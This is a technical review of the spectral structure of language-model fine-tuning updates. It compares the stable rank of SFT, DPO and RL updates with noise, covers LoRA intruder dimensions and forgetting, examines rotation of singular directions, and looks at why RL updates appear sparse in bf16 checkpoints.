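Altaf measured all five quantities on the same updates and set each one beside its value for noise. For his own training runs, the noise was the difference between two independent random initialisations of the same model. For released models, he drew a Gaussian matrix of the same shape as each update. Random-matrix theory predicts the stable rank of such noise closely. For an m-by-n matrix it is about

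mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and up to about half for the elongated matrices in these models.

The table gives his results for SFT on Qwen2.5-0.5B as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over the 168 attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Pretrained weights | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 2% |
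| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.590 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.436 | 78% |

The threshold count, which includes singular values above 1% of the largest, is only 2% lower for the Qwen update than for random noise. The stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower. In the other model, SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank of the SFT update is about 14 times lower than that of noise. The threshold count also depends heavily on its cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 10% of the largest singular value puts the Qwen update 18% below noise.

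Both descriptions hold because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction in each Qwen matrix holds 4.2% of the energy on average, seven times its share in noise, but the remaining directions hold the other 95.8%. In the model's 896-by-896 query matrices, the update's stable rank is about 29, compared with 226 for noise. A single outlier doesn't explain the gap, since removing the top direction from both still leaves the update at 0.126 and noise at 0.440.

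Noise is a weak baseline because any trained matrix has some structure. Even the difference between two unrelated OLMo checkpoints has less than a quarter of the stable rank of noise. The updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, which are a stricter baseline. The updates' stable rank is lower by a little under half in Qwen and by 75–86% in SmolLM2, depending on the training data. Exceptions include the matrices that carry Qwen's feed-forward results back to the residual stream, where the SFT update and the pretrained weights are about equally concentrated.

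The singular values of a purely random square matrix decline almost linearly over most of their range, so a near-linear tail in an update's singular values does not show whether training or noise produced it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports such a tail in RLVR updates, where the first singular value is notably large, the next few fall quickly, and the rest decline almost linearly. The paper takes this regular decline as a sign that training, rather than random noise, produced the tail, but noise accumulated over many optimiser steps remains a plausible source for much of it.

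### Whether the shape depends on what the model learned

Some researchers hold that alignment training is superficial, meaning that it mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. On that view, a concentrated update might look like the small, targeted footprint of instruction tuning. Altaf tested this by training the same two models on other kinds of text, with the optimiser settings and the number of training tokens held fixed:

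| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia or code gives nearly the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, the stable rank depends on the data, and the differences are larger than the variation between runs, since repeating a run with a new seed and data sample changed it by at most 0.0003. The SFT update still falls between those from Wikipedia and code. The code runs had fewer optimiser steps for the same number of tokens, so Altaf repeated them with the steps matched to SFT. This moved the code updates further from the SFT ones (to 0.114 and 0.042), so the smaller number of steps did not cause the difference.

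The shuffled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in a single direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Shuffling leaves little to learn beyond how often each word occurs, which suggested that the update was mainly pushing the model towards frequent tokens. But Altaf found that the top directions of the SFT and code updates also line up with token frequency in late layers, so token frequency doesn't explain why shuffled text stands out, and he offers no other explanation. The result at least shows that a low stable rank isn't evidence of precise, purposeful learning.

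Preference tuning gave a similar result. The DPO run with half its preference labels swapped produced an update with stable rank 0.055, against 0.053 for the run with real labels. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) tracks the entropy effective rank during preference tuning and finds that the update concentrates in a small group of leading directions, with a substantial tail of weaker ones. Altaf's swapped-label run suggests that such a group can form even when the data contains no net preference.

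Updates with the same spectrum can still point in different directions, so Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of two updates to each matrix and measured how far the two sets overlap. A score of 1 means that they span the same space, and random sets score 0.02–0.04. On Qwen, repeating a run with a new seed and a fresh sample of similar data gives an overlap of 0.26–0.32, while switching to another kind of ordinary text gives 0.20–0.22. The gap is wider on SmolLM2, where the corresponding overlaps are 0.34–0.51 and 0.12–0.13. The data therefore affects the strongest directions, but even updates from Wikipedia and code overlap much more than random sets do. For DPO, two runs with real labels overlap by 0.28, and the run with swapped labels overlaps with the first of them by 0.27. However, half of the swapped run's labels were still correct, and the real preference learning was weak,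 so stronger preference training could produce a clearer difference.

### Released models and the rounding problem

All thirteen pairs of released checkpoints that Altaf measured show the same pattern of strong directions and a long tail. Their threshold counts are between 91% and 99% of the maximum, and their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. A large model can have many strong directions. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 243 singular values per matrix exceed the largest one that noise of the same overall size would have, compared with 22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

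Rounding limits what can be measured in the smallest updates. A checkpoint released in bf16 keeps about 8 significant bits of each weight, and the rounding error adds a small noise-like matrix to the measured difference. Altaf simulated this error for each pair and counted the directions of the update that are stronger than the strongest direction of the error. The share is 91–100% for most pairs, but 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13% for the OLMo 2 DPO stage and 3% for the OLMo 2 RL stage.

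Rounding complicates the finding that RL updates have nearly full rank. The OLMo RL update has a threshold count of 92%, even though almost none of its directions rise above what rounding could produce. Its stable rank, 0.013 against 0.336 for noise, is more trustworthy because the many tiny singular values that rounding adds hardly affect it. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training or RL from these two stages, and nobody has yet repeated his comparison on a large RL run with the weights saved at full precision.

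His study has other limits. It is the work of one independent researcher, who is withholding the code and the singular values while the paper is under review. The controlled runs used models of 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters and about two million tokens per pass through the data. He repeated most of the runs only once, and ran DPO on a single model. The measurements on released models extend to 8 billion parameters, but those models differ in data, recipe and length of training at once. The gap between the threshold count and the stable rank is well supported because it appears in every pair, but the claim that instruction tuning produces no distinctive pattern rests on two small models.

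### Whether a few directions carry the behaviour

A direction's energy may not match its importance to the model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the update from an RL run, kept only the top singular direction of each matrix, rescaled it to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. Across eight models and five RL algorithms, the resulting models came close to the fully trained ones on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, with an average of 99.17%. Models trained by SFT, or by distillation (imitating a stronger model's outputs), needed many more directions.

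This is the best evidence for a low-rank account of RL, but the 99% figure overstates how much of the performance gain the top direction recovers. Cai and colleagues describe the figure as the share of the gain recovered, but they define relative accuracy as the reduced model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If a base model scores 60 and RL raises it to 80, a reduced model that scores 79.2 has a relative accuracy of 99% but has recovered 96% of the gain. A reduced model that recovered none of the gain would still have a relative accuracy of 75%.

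Rescaling the top direction to the Frobenius norm of the whole update multiplies it by the square root of the stable rank. With a stable rank of 25, the direction becomes five times stronger than it was after RL. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, performance rose quickly at first and peaked at about 0.7 of the full update's norm, whereas the unscaled direction in this example would have only 0.2 of that norm. The experiment therefore shows that one suitably amplified direction per matrix is enough to produce most of the improvement, but not that it would do so at its original strength.

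The contrast with SFT is also hard to interpret, because the SFT and distillation updates were 10 to 100 times larger than the RL ones. Learning rate and training length largely determine an update's size, so the contrast may reflect those settings as much as the objective. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* also finds, as Cai and colleagues did, that the reasoning improvement comes mainly from the top direction, but it reports that this direction does not hold most of the update's energy and that the update's effective rank remains substantial.

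Altaf removed the tail from an instruction-tuned model instead. In Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the weakest 17% or so of the directions, which hold 1.1% of the update's energy, made no measurable difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Keeping only about the strongest eighth of the directions removed 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3% on 300 problems. The model also more often failed to give a final answer. The tail as a whole was therefore useful here, although its weakest part was not. GSM8K is an insensitive test of this, because the base model already scored 59.5% with worked examples in its prompt and post-training had added only about five points.

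### What rank implies for the activations

The rank and singular values of the full weight matrix, which researchers sometimes measure instead of those of the update, hardly change during training. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, treated the singular values of each matrix as one long vector. In models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after post-training exceeded 0.9999 in every case. This stability is no evidence that the activations stayed comparable, because a random update also barely changes such measures. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the entropy effective rank of the weights by 0.13%, while a random update of the same size changed it by 0.50% and ruined the model's arithmetic.

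The stable rank of ΔW has a more direct bearing on activations, because it shows how unevenly the update treats different inputs. Take a square matrix of width n. For a typical random input of length 1, the update changes the output by about ‖ΔW‖ / √n, with ‖ΔW‖ the Frobenius norm. For an input along the top singular direction, the change is σ₁. The ratio between the two is

√(n / stable rank)

The ratio is 5.6 for the query matrices in Altaf's Qwen SFT run and 7.7 for those in SmolLM2, compared with 2 for noise. An average over random inputs would therefore understate the change severalfold for inputs that lie along the strongest direction.

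There is some reason to think that real inputs lie along the strong directions more than random ones would. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of an error signal and the activation vector that entered the matrix. If the optimiser followed the gradient exactly, every input direction of the update would be a combination of activations the model produced during training. Adam's rescaling distorts this relation but does not entirely remove it. Components that many tokens share can build up over steps into a few strong directions, while the rest partly cancel and form the tail of weaker directions. Altaf suggests that the update may be concentrated because gradients are approximately low rank, but did not test this.

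## Whether LoRA, SFT and RL disturb the pretrained directions

A fine-tuning update ΔW can strengthen the directions that the pretrained matrix W already uses, rotate them, or add new ones. The size and rank of ΔW don't determine which of these it does, so researchers decompose each weight matrix before and after training and compare the results. Their measurements show a clear difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning but conflict on whether RL differs from SFT.

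### Comparing a matrix before and after training

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use two measures. Spectral drift compares the singular values, listed from largest to smallest:

drift = ‖σ(tuned) − σ(base)‖ / ‖σ(base)‖

Principal angles compare the spaces spanned by the strongest directions of the base and tuned matrices. Let the columns of U be the k strongest output directions of the base matrix, and let the columns of U′ be those of the tuned matrix. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. If every angle is zero, the spaces are identical. If an angle is 90 degrees, some combination of the tuned matrix's k strongest directions is perpendicular to all k of the base matrix's. The same calculation works for the input directions.

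Comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing individual singular vectors, which are unstable when two singular values are close. For example, a matrix with 5.01 and 5.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its singular directions. Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries rotates the input and output directions by 22.5 degrees, although the update is 0.1% of the matrix's size and changes no output by more than 0.1%. The same update to a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 5 rotates the directions by only 0.06 degrees.

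Wedin's theorem makes this dependence on the gap precise. When the update is small compared with the gap, the largest principal angle θ satisfies approximately

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the spectral norm of the update, σₖ is the smallest singular value inside the leading group, and σₖ₊₁ is the largest one outside it. Spectral drift has a simpler limit, since it can never exceed the relative update size.

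These measures are more relevant to shared directions than the size of the weight change is. A layer responds most to the leading input directions of the matrices that take input from the residual stream, and it contributes most along the leading output directions of the matrices that add to the stream. If fine-tuning leaves both sets of directions in place, the layers still use the stream in much the same way.

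A rotation of the residual stream would have to appear in every matrix connected to it. If only one matrix's singular vectors rotate, that layer responds to or contributes something different, while the rest of the network keeps using the old coordinates.

### What LoRA restricts

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W(tuned) = W + (α/r)BA

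Here r is the rank of the update, not its relative size. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The developer chooses the scaling constant α and the rank r, which is usually far below m and n. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training begins exactly at the base model.

For an m-by-n weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains mn numbers, and LoRA at rank r trains r(m + n). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is 16.8 million numbers against 131,072 at rank 16. At rank 2,048 the counts are equal, but LoRA's update can still use only half of the available directions.

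LoRA restricts the rank of the update but not its size. Doubling every entry of B doubles the update and leaves its rank unchanged. At a given size, a low-rank update is much stronger along its main directions than an update spread across many directions. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random entries with a typical size of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82 and a largest singular value of about 2.6. An update with 5% of that norm has a largest singular value of about 0.13 if it is spread out like noise, but 4.1 if it has rank one. The rank-one update would create the strongest direction in the matrix. Pretrained matrices have some much larger singular values than random ones, but the largest singular value of a concentrated update can still exceed most of them.

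### New dominant directions

The main finding of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* is that LoRA creates strong singular vectors unlike any in the base matrix. The researchers compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each tuned matrix with every singular vector of the base matrix. They call a tuned vector an intruder dimension if its cosine with every base vector is below a chosen threshold. They tested Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues, tuned on code or mathematics, and RoBERTa-base models tuned on six classification tasks. They also examined LLaMA-7B models tuned to follow instructions.

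Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder dimension, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced many, at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B and up to 16 in RoBERTa. A rank-2,048 LoRA model tuned on mathematics had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned model. Changing the random seed made no difference, and four variants of LoRA showed the same effect. Intruder dimensions develop gradually during training, as their singular values grow and their directions shift. Their number rises with the amount of data, then levels off.

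An intruder dimension is a new combination of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. The singular vectors of a full-rank 4,096-by-4,096 matrix span the whole space, so every vector is a mixture of them. A vector that mixes them all equally has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. After fine-tuning, the matrix acts strongly along the mixture that forms the intruder dimension.

The scaling constant α matters as well as the rank r. With α = 2r, the factor α/r is 2 at every rank. With α fixed at 8, it falls from 1 at rank 8 to 1/32 at rank 256. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, models with α = 8 had intruder dimensions at every rank, including very high ones, and their updates had a much lower effective rank. They did as well on the target task as models with α = 2r but forgot more of their pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that the 1/r factor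 makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank. The two results may be related, because with α fixed, a high-rank adapter can train much like a low-rank one and so may not use its extra directions.

### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

LoRA models usually forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, despite their intruder dimensions. Biderman and colleagues found this for code and mathematics, but LoRA had also learned some of those tasks less well, which could explain the difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compared RoBERTa models that had reached the same accuracy by either method, and the LoRA models still forgot less. The researchers measured RoBERTa's forgetting by its loss on a sample of its pretraining data, and Llama-2's by its scores on three unrelated benchmarks of common sense and science.

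LoRA models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. Across RoBERTa models trained on one task with different learning rates and training lengths, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97. In Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. These correlations don't isolate the effect of the intruders, because a higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, which could increase forgetting by itself.

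To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model tuned on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, reducing them to 70% also removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

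This experiment shows that the tuned models did not need their intruders at full strength, but it is weaker evidence that intruders cause more forgetting than other parts of the update. An intruder comes mostly from ΔW, so weakening it moves the model back towards the base model. We would expect any such move to restore some of the old behaviour, whatever its direction. Weakening a pretrained direction, by contrast, removes something the base model had. A better control would remove an equally large piece of ΔW that contained no intruder.

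Repeated LoRA training reverses LoRA's usual advantage of forgetting less than full fine-tuning. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks much faster than the fully fine-tuned model. The LoRA models with the lowest ranks had the most intruder dimensions and lost the most performance. A single LoRA stage may therefore disturb the pretrained structure less than a series of merged ones.

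### Why very low rank is enough for RL

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, including rank one according to Zhu and colleagues. The lab had expected RL to need very little capacity because rewards carry little information. A reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong conveys at most one bit, so 100,000 attempts convey at most 100,000 bits. A rank-one update to each of 224 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096 has about 1.8 million trainable parameters. LoRA's placement still matters, because adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing these results, reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

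These results don't show whether training LoRA with RL would disturb the leading directions. The models in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* came from supervised training. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for RL, but they compared the resulting models' accuracy, not their singular vectors.

Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts B and A from the strongest singular components of W and freezes the remainder, so that training acts on the leading directions from the start. They expected this to suit RL poorly. To test it, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 200 steps with ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, and repeated the comparison at rank 64 on Llama-3.2-3B. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in either model, and at the higher learning rates training with PiSSA often collapsed early.

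They attribute the collapse to updates along the leading directions, but the starting values of B and A could also explain it. The change in BA at each step depends on the current sizes of B and A. PiSSA starts both from large singular components, whereas LoRA starts B at zero, so the same nominal learning rate can change the weights much faster in PiSSA.

### Whether RL preserves more than SFT

Zhu and colleagues compared how RL and SFT affect singular values and directions in three settings. In the first, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with SFT and then RL. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already had supervised training on a stronger model's outputs, received more than 3,000 further steps of RL. In the third, two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained by SFT and one by RL, reached similar scores on mathematics.

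In all three, RL barely changed the singular values and rotated the leading subspaces only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues plot these results but give no summary numbers. They found the same small changes in six models trained with RL to use tools or act over many steps, and in two Llama-3-8B models trained on preference pairs. They conclude that in RL, unlike in SFT, the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates away from the leading directions.

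The size of the updates could explain much of this contrast, even if nothing steered them. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT update was about 33 times as large as the RL update. If the two had the same shape, the limit on rotation from Wedin's theorem would be about 33 times as large for SFT. The limit on spectral drift is stricter still. The RL update in Granite was 0.03%, so it cannot have caused more than 0.03% drift, whatever its direction. The two Qwen3-14B models were matched on mathematics scores, which does not make their updates the same size. Zhu and colleagues did not scale an SFT and an RL update to the same norm, or compare each with a random update of its own size, either of which would have been a fairer test.

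They also looked at which individual weights change. They made a low-rank approximation of each base matrix from its strongest singular components, and defined the principal weights as the positions where this approximation has its largest entries. RL changed fewer of the principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights that started out small.

Rounding complicates this result, because bf16 cannot record a small change to a large weight. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would appear unchanged more often even if RL pushed every weight equally. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights with small original values, the overlap with RL's changes fell further. Rounding would also cause this, since the remaining principal weights are mostly large. Comparing principal and other weights of equal magnitude would separate the effect of rounding from any difference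 in how RL pushes them.

Their training experiments provide a more direct test. They ran RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while allowing only selected weights to change, and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
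| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Not principal, or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst scores, but they were just 1.5 points or so lower than those from training the other half. So principal weights are still useful for RL in this model, though somewhat less so than the others. The claim that SFT tends to update principal weights is less well supported, because the evidence comes largely from SFT methods designed to train them.

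### The rotation test

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained structure determines where RL's changes fall. They inserted a rotation between the value and output matrices of each attention head, in the form

W(value) → W(value)R and W(output) → W(output)R

In their notation the output matrix acts through its transpose, so the two rotations cancel (RRᵀ = I) and the model's function stays the same. They applied these rotations in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the heads in layer 20. They then ran RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an independent run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and remained high elsewhere.

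They interpret this as causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers RL, but the overlap would have fallen even if RL had made the same functional change to both models. A change of ΔW in the original value matrix becomes ΔWR in the rotated one, which has its large entries in different positions. Reordering the heads also moves the entries. The test does show that the pattern of changed positions depends on the coordinates of the weights. Testing whether the update keeps the same relation to the singular directions would require undoing the rotation before comparing the two runs.

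### The rescale-and-rotate account

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe SFT and RL as doing essentially the same thing. If the base matrix is UΣVᵀ, with Σ holding its singular values, their model of post-training is

W(tuned) ≈ (UQ)(cΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

The number c multiplies all the singular values, and the orthogonal matrix Q mixes the singular vectors in the same way on both sides.

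Their evidence for rescaling is the average ratio of tuned to base singular values across layers, excluding the smallest 10% of the values. The distilled models in the table learned from long worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The last row compares two different pretrained models with the same architecture.

| Comparison | Query | Value | Output | Feed-forward down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
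| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 0.971 | 0.951 | 1.355 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 1.004 | 0.993 | 1.411 | 1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.994 | 0.986 | 1.395 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.629 | 0.697 |

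For the tuned models, the ratio varies little within each type of matrix, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, compared with up to 0.17 between two pretrained models. But several of the ratios are so close to 1 that there is hardly any rescaling to explain. The uniform 10% reduction in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is larger. One possible cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, but He and Cao do not test this.

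The attention output matrices of the distilled models are the exception. Their singular values rose by 36–41%, so the relative update must be about that large too, far above the 1–13% range for ordinary post-training. In the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplying the value and output ratios suggests that attention adds about 29% more to the residual stream for the same input and attention pattern. The directions could keep their meaning even though such a change moves the activations a long way. He and Cao suggest that the larger output matrices make the model less likely to end its answer, which would lengthen its reasoning, but their experiments changed all types of matrix at once.

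In one of those experiments, they replaced the tuned model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by one rounded constant for each type of matrix. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K but fell from 30.4% to 26.0% on GPQA. The distilled model's GSM8K score rose from 62.9% to 69.5%, possibly because its answers became shorter and fewer reached the 1,024-token limit. Substituting singular values from the other pretrained model reduced every score to zero, but those values were about a third smaller overall, so the collapse was not necessarily due to the shape of their distribution.

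### Why both sides rotate together

Almost any small update produces matching rotations, so they are weaker evidence of a special law of post-training than He and Cao suggest. Let e be the part of ΔW that links singular directions i and j. The update mixes those directions by an amount on the order of e / (σᵢ − σⱼ), while the mismatch between the input-side and output-side rotations is on the order of e / (σᵢ + σⱼ). For singular values of 5.01 and 5.00, the rotation is therefore about 1,000 times as sensitive to the update as the mismatch is. Small random noise would also rotate both sides together. He and Cao compared post-training with a different pretrained model, a much larger change, rather than with a small random update.

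They also tried to show that the paired rotation carries the meaning learned in post-training. When they kept the tuned singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix but used the base model's on the other, all their models produced nonsense. Applying the first side's rotation to the second brought the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B back up to 84.5% on GSM8K. The same procedure worked less reliably in the feed-forward matrices, where one version of this model reached only 61.5% and one version of the distilled Qwen2.5-14B collapsed.

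The small matrix with 5.01 and 5.00 on its diagonal shows why mixing old and new vectors is destructive. The real update changed that matrix by 0.1%, but combining the new output directions with the old input directions would turn every output by 22.5 degrees, a change of about 39%. The collapse therefore shows that input and output directions have to stay paired, which is true of any matrix, and doesn't show that the rotation contains what the model learned.

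### Whether the two accounts agree

Zhu and colleagues disagree with He and Cao partly because the two studies use different measures. Multiplying every singular value by 0.9 gives a spectral drift of 10%, which Zhu and colleagues would count as a change to the spectrum, while He and Cao would say that the distribution had kept its shape. Both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the 36% increase in the output matrices would produce a large drift without turning any singular direction.

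Their measures of rotation also differ. If two of the ten leading directions mix with each other during fine-tuning, the space spanned by all ten stays the same, so the principal angles between the original and fine-tuned subspaces are all zero, but He and Cao's matrix Q would still show the mixing. So individual singular vectors can rotate a good deal while the leading subspace hardly moves.

The remaining disagreement is over SFT and RL. He and Cao examined three RL-trained models, found the same two patterns, if anything more regular than after SFT, and concluded that the methods have equivalent effects. They also found that the strongest singular vectors rotate least in their supervised models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT targets them. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* likewise found that the ten strongest vectors stayed recognisable after full fine-tuning. The simplest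 reading of all three studies is that full fine-tuning, whether SFT or RL, mostly preserves the strongest directions, whose singular values tend to be far apart, and that RL disturbs them less mainly because its updates are smaller. Heavy SFT can still disturb them considerably, as Zhu and colleagues' results show.

### What this implies for a shared basis

In He and Cao's account of "consistent orthogonal transformations", each matrix has its own Q, and the consistency is between the two sides of that matrix. They report no test of whether the matrices that share the residual stream rotated together, so their results don't establish that the whole model has moved to a new set of coordinates.

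He and Cao's result is evidence against a large rotation of the stream. The query matrix takes its input from the stream but sends its output to the attention calculation. If the stream had rotated by R, the matrix's input directions would have turned and its output directions would not. The mismatch between the two sides would grow with the rotation, but He and Cao found that they nearly match. Their mismatch score is hard to interpret on its own, because even two unrelated rotations in 4,096 dimensions score only about 0.022. The more useful evidence is that tuned models score well below the pair of different pretrained models.

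The normalisation weights also support a shared basis. Each normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a separate weight, and He and Cao found a cosine of almost exactly 1 between these weights before and after post-training, so the relative scaling of the coordinates hardly changed. The unembedding gives weaker support because the rotations of its input and output directions did not match in some parts, which may alter how the model converts certain stream directions into token scores.

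LoRA's intruder dimensions need not change the shared coordinates either. In a matrix that adds to the residual stream, an intruder adds a strong new component along one direction, and the other matrices can still use the rest of the stream as before. At that layer, the new component would not affect a base-model probe perpendicular to that direction, but it could greatly change the readings of a probe along it.

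## How many weights change, and why RL updates look sparse

Another way to describe a fine-tuning update is to count the weights it leaves unchanged. Studies of RL have reported that as many as 96% of weights stay the same. These figures are weak evidence that the base and tuned models are nearly the same network, because the count depends heavily on how a study tests for a change, and most of the apparent sparsity comes from the number format that stores the weights.

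### Three tests for an unchanged weight

Update sparsity is the fraction of weights that pass some test for being unchanged. The test matters because bf16 can represent only certain values. Its 8 significant bits give 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. The spacing is 0.00012 between 1/64 (about 0.016) and 1/32 (about 0.031), and 0.0078 between 1 and 2.

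Mukherjee and colleagues treat two bf16 weights as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if the difference is at most 0.1% of the larger value. Distinct bf16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if all 16 bits match. Verma counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the base weights in its tensor.

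In a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, moving a weight of 0.02 to the next bf16 value changes it by 0.00012. This counts as a change under the first two tests but not under Verma's, which requires 0.0002 in this matrix. Moving a weight of 0.001 to the next value changes it by only 0.0000076, which counts only under the bitwise test.

For weights larger than about 0.002, the bf16 spacing exceeds 10⁻⁵, and the fixed tolerance gives the same answer as the bitwise test. For smaller weights it overlooks some real changes. It can therefore overstate the sparsity of a bf16 checkpoint but never understate it. (Zhu and colleagues warn of errors in both directions, but their example of the opposite error uses the numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002, which bf16 cannot store.)

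### What the counts show

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after RL or preference tuning. In their main results, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The figure was 86.0% even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of RL applied directly to a pretrained model. Three SFT stages left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly all layers and matrices, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

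The paper's appendix repeats the count with smaller tolerances. At 10⁻⁸, which is almost a bitwise test, sparsity falls from 96.0% to 71.8% in the model where it was highest, and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a Mistral model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm. In DeepSeek Math 7B it barely changes, from 68.5% to 68.1%. The appendix also includes a preference-tuned Mistral model with a sparsity of 53.2% at the original tolerance, well below the range in the main results.

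Zhu and colleagues applied the bitwise test to a mostly newer set of models. Sparsity ranged from 36% to 92% after RL and from 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 10⁻⁵ tolerance again and found that 60.4% of weights were unchanged in one SFT model, compared with 46.5% in an RL model. High sparsity is therefore common after RL, but it doesn't reliably distinguish RL from SFT.

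| Test for "unchanged" | After RL or preference tuning | After SFT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10⁻⁵ | 68.5–96.0%, and one model at 53.2% | 6–15% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Within 10⁻⁸ | 50.4–87.6% | not reported | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Same 16 bits | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Within 10⁻⁵ | 46.5–85.7% | 2.3–60.4% | *Sparsity Curse* |
| Within 1% of the tensor's standard deviation | 100.00% | not reported | Verma |

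Both of the newer studies measured the same two RL checkpoints. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, *Sparsity Curse* reports that 77.4% of weights were unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%. For DeepCoder, its coding counterpart, the figures are 70.3% and 45.5%. The difference in tests probably explains only part of these gaps, because the tests give different results only for weights with magnitudes below roughly 0.002. Such weights make up little more than 5% of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same size and family. The rest may come from how each team loaded or converted the files.

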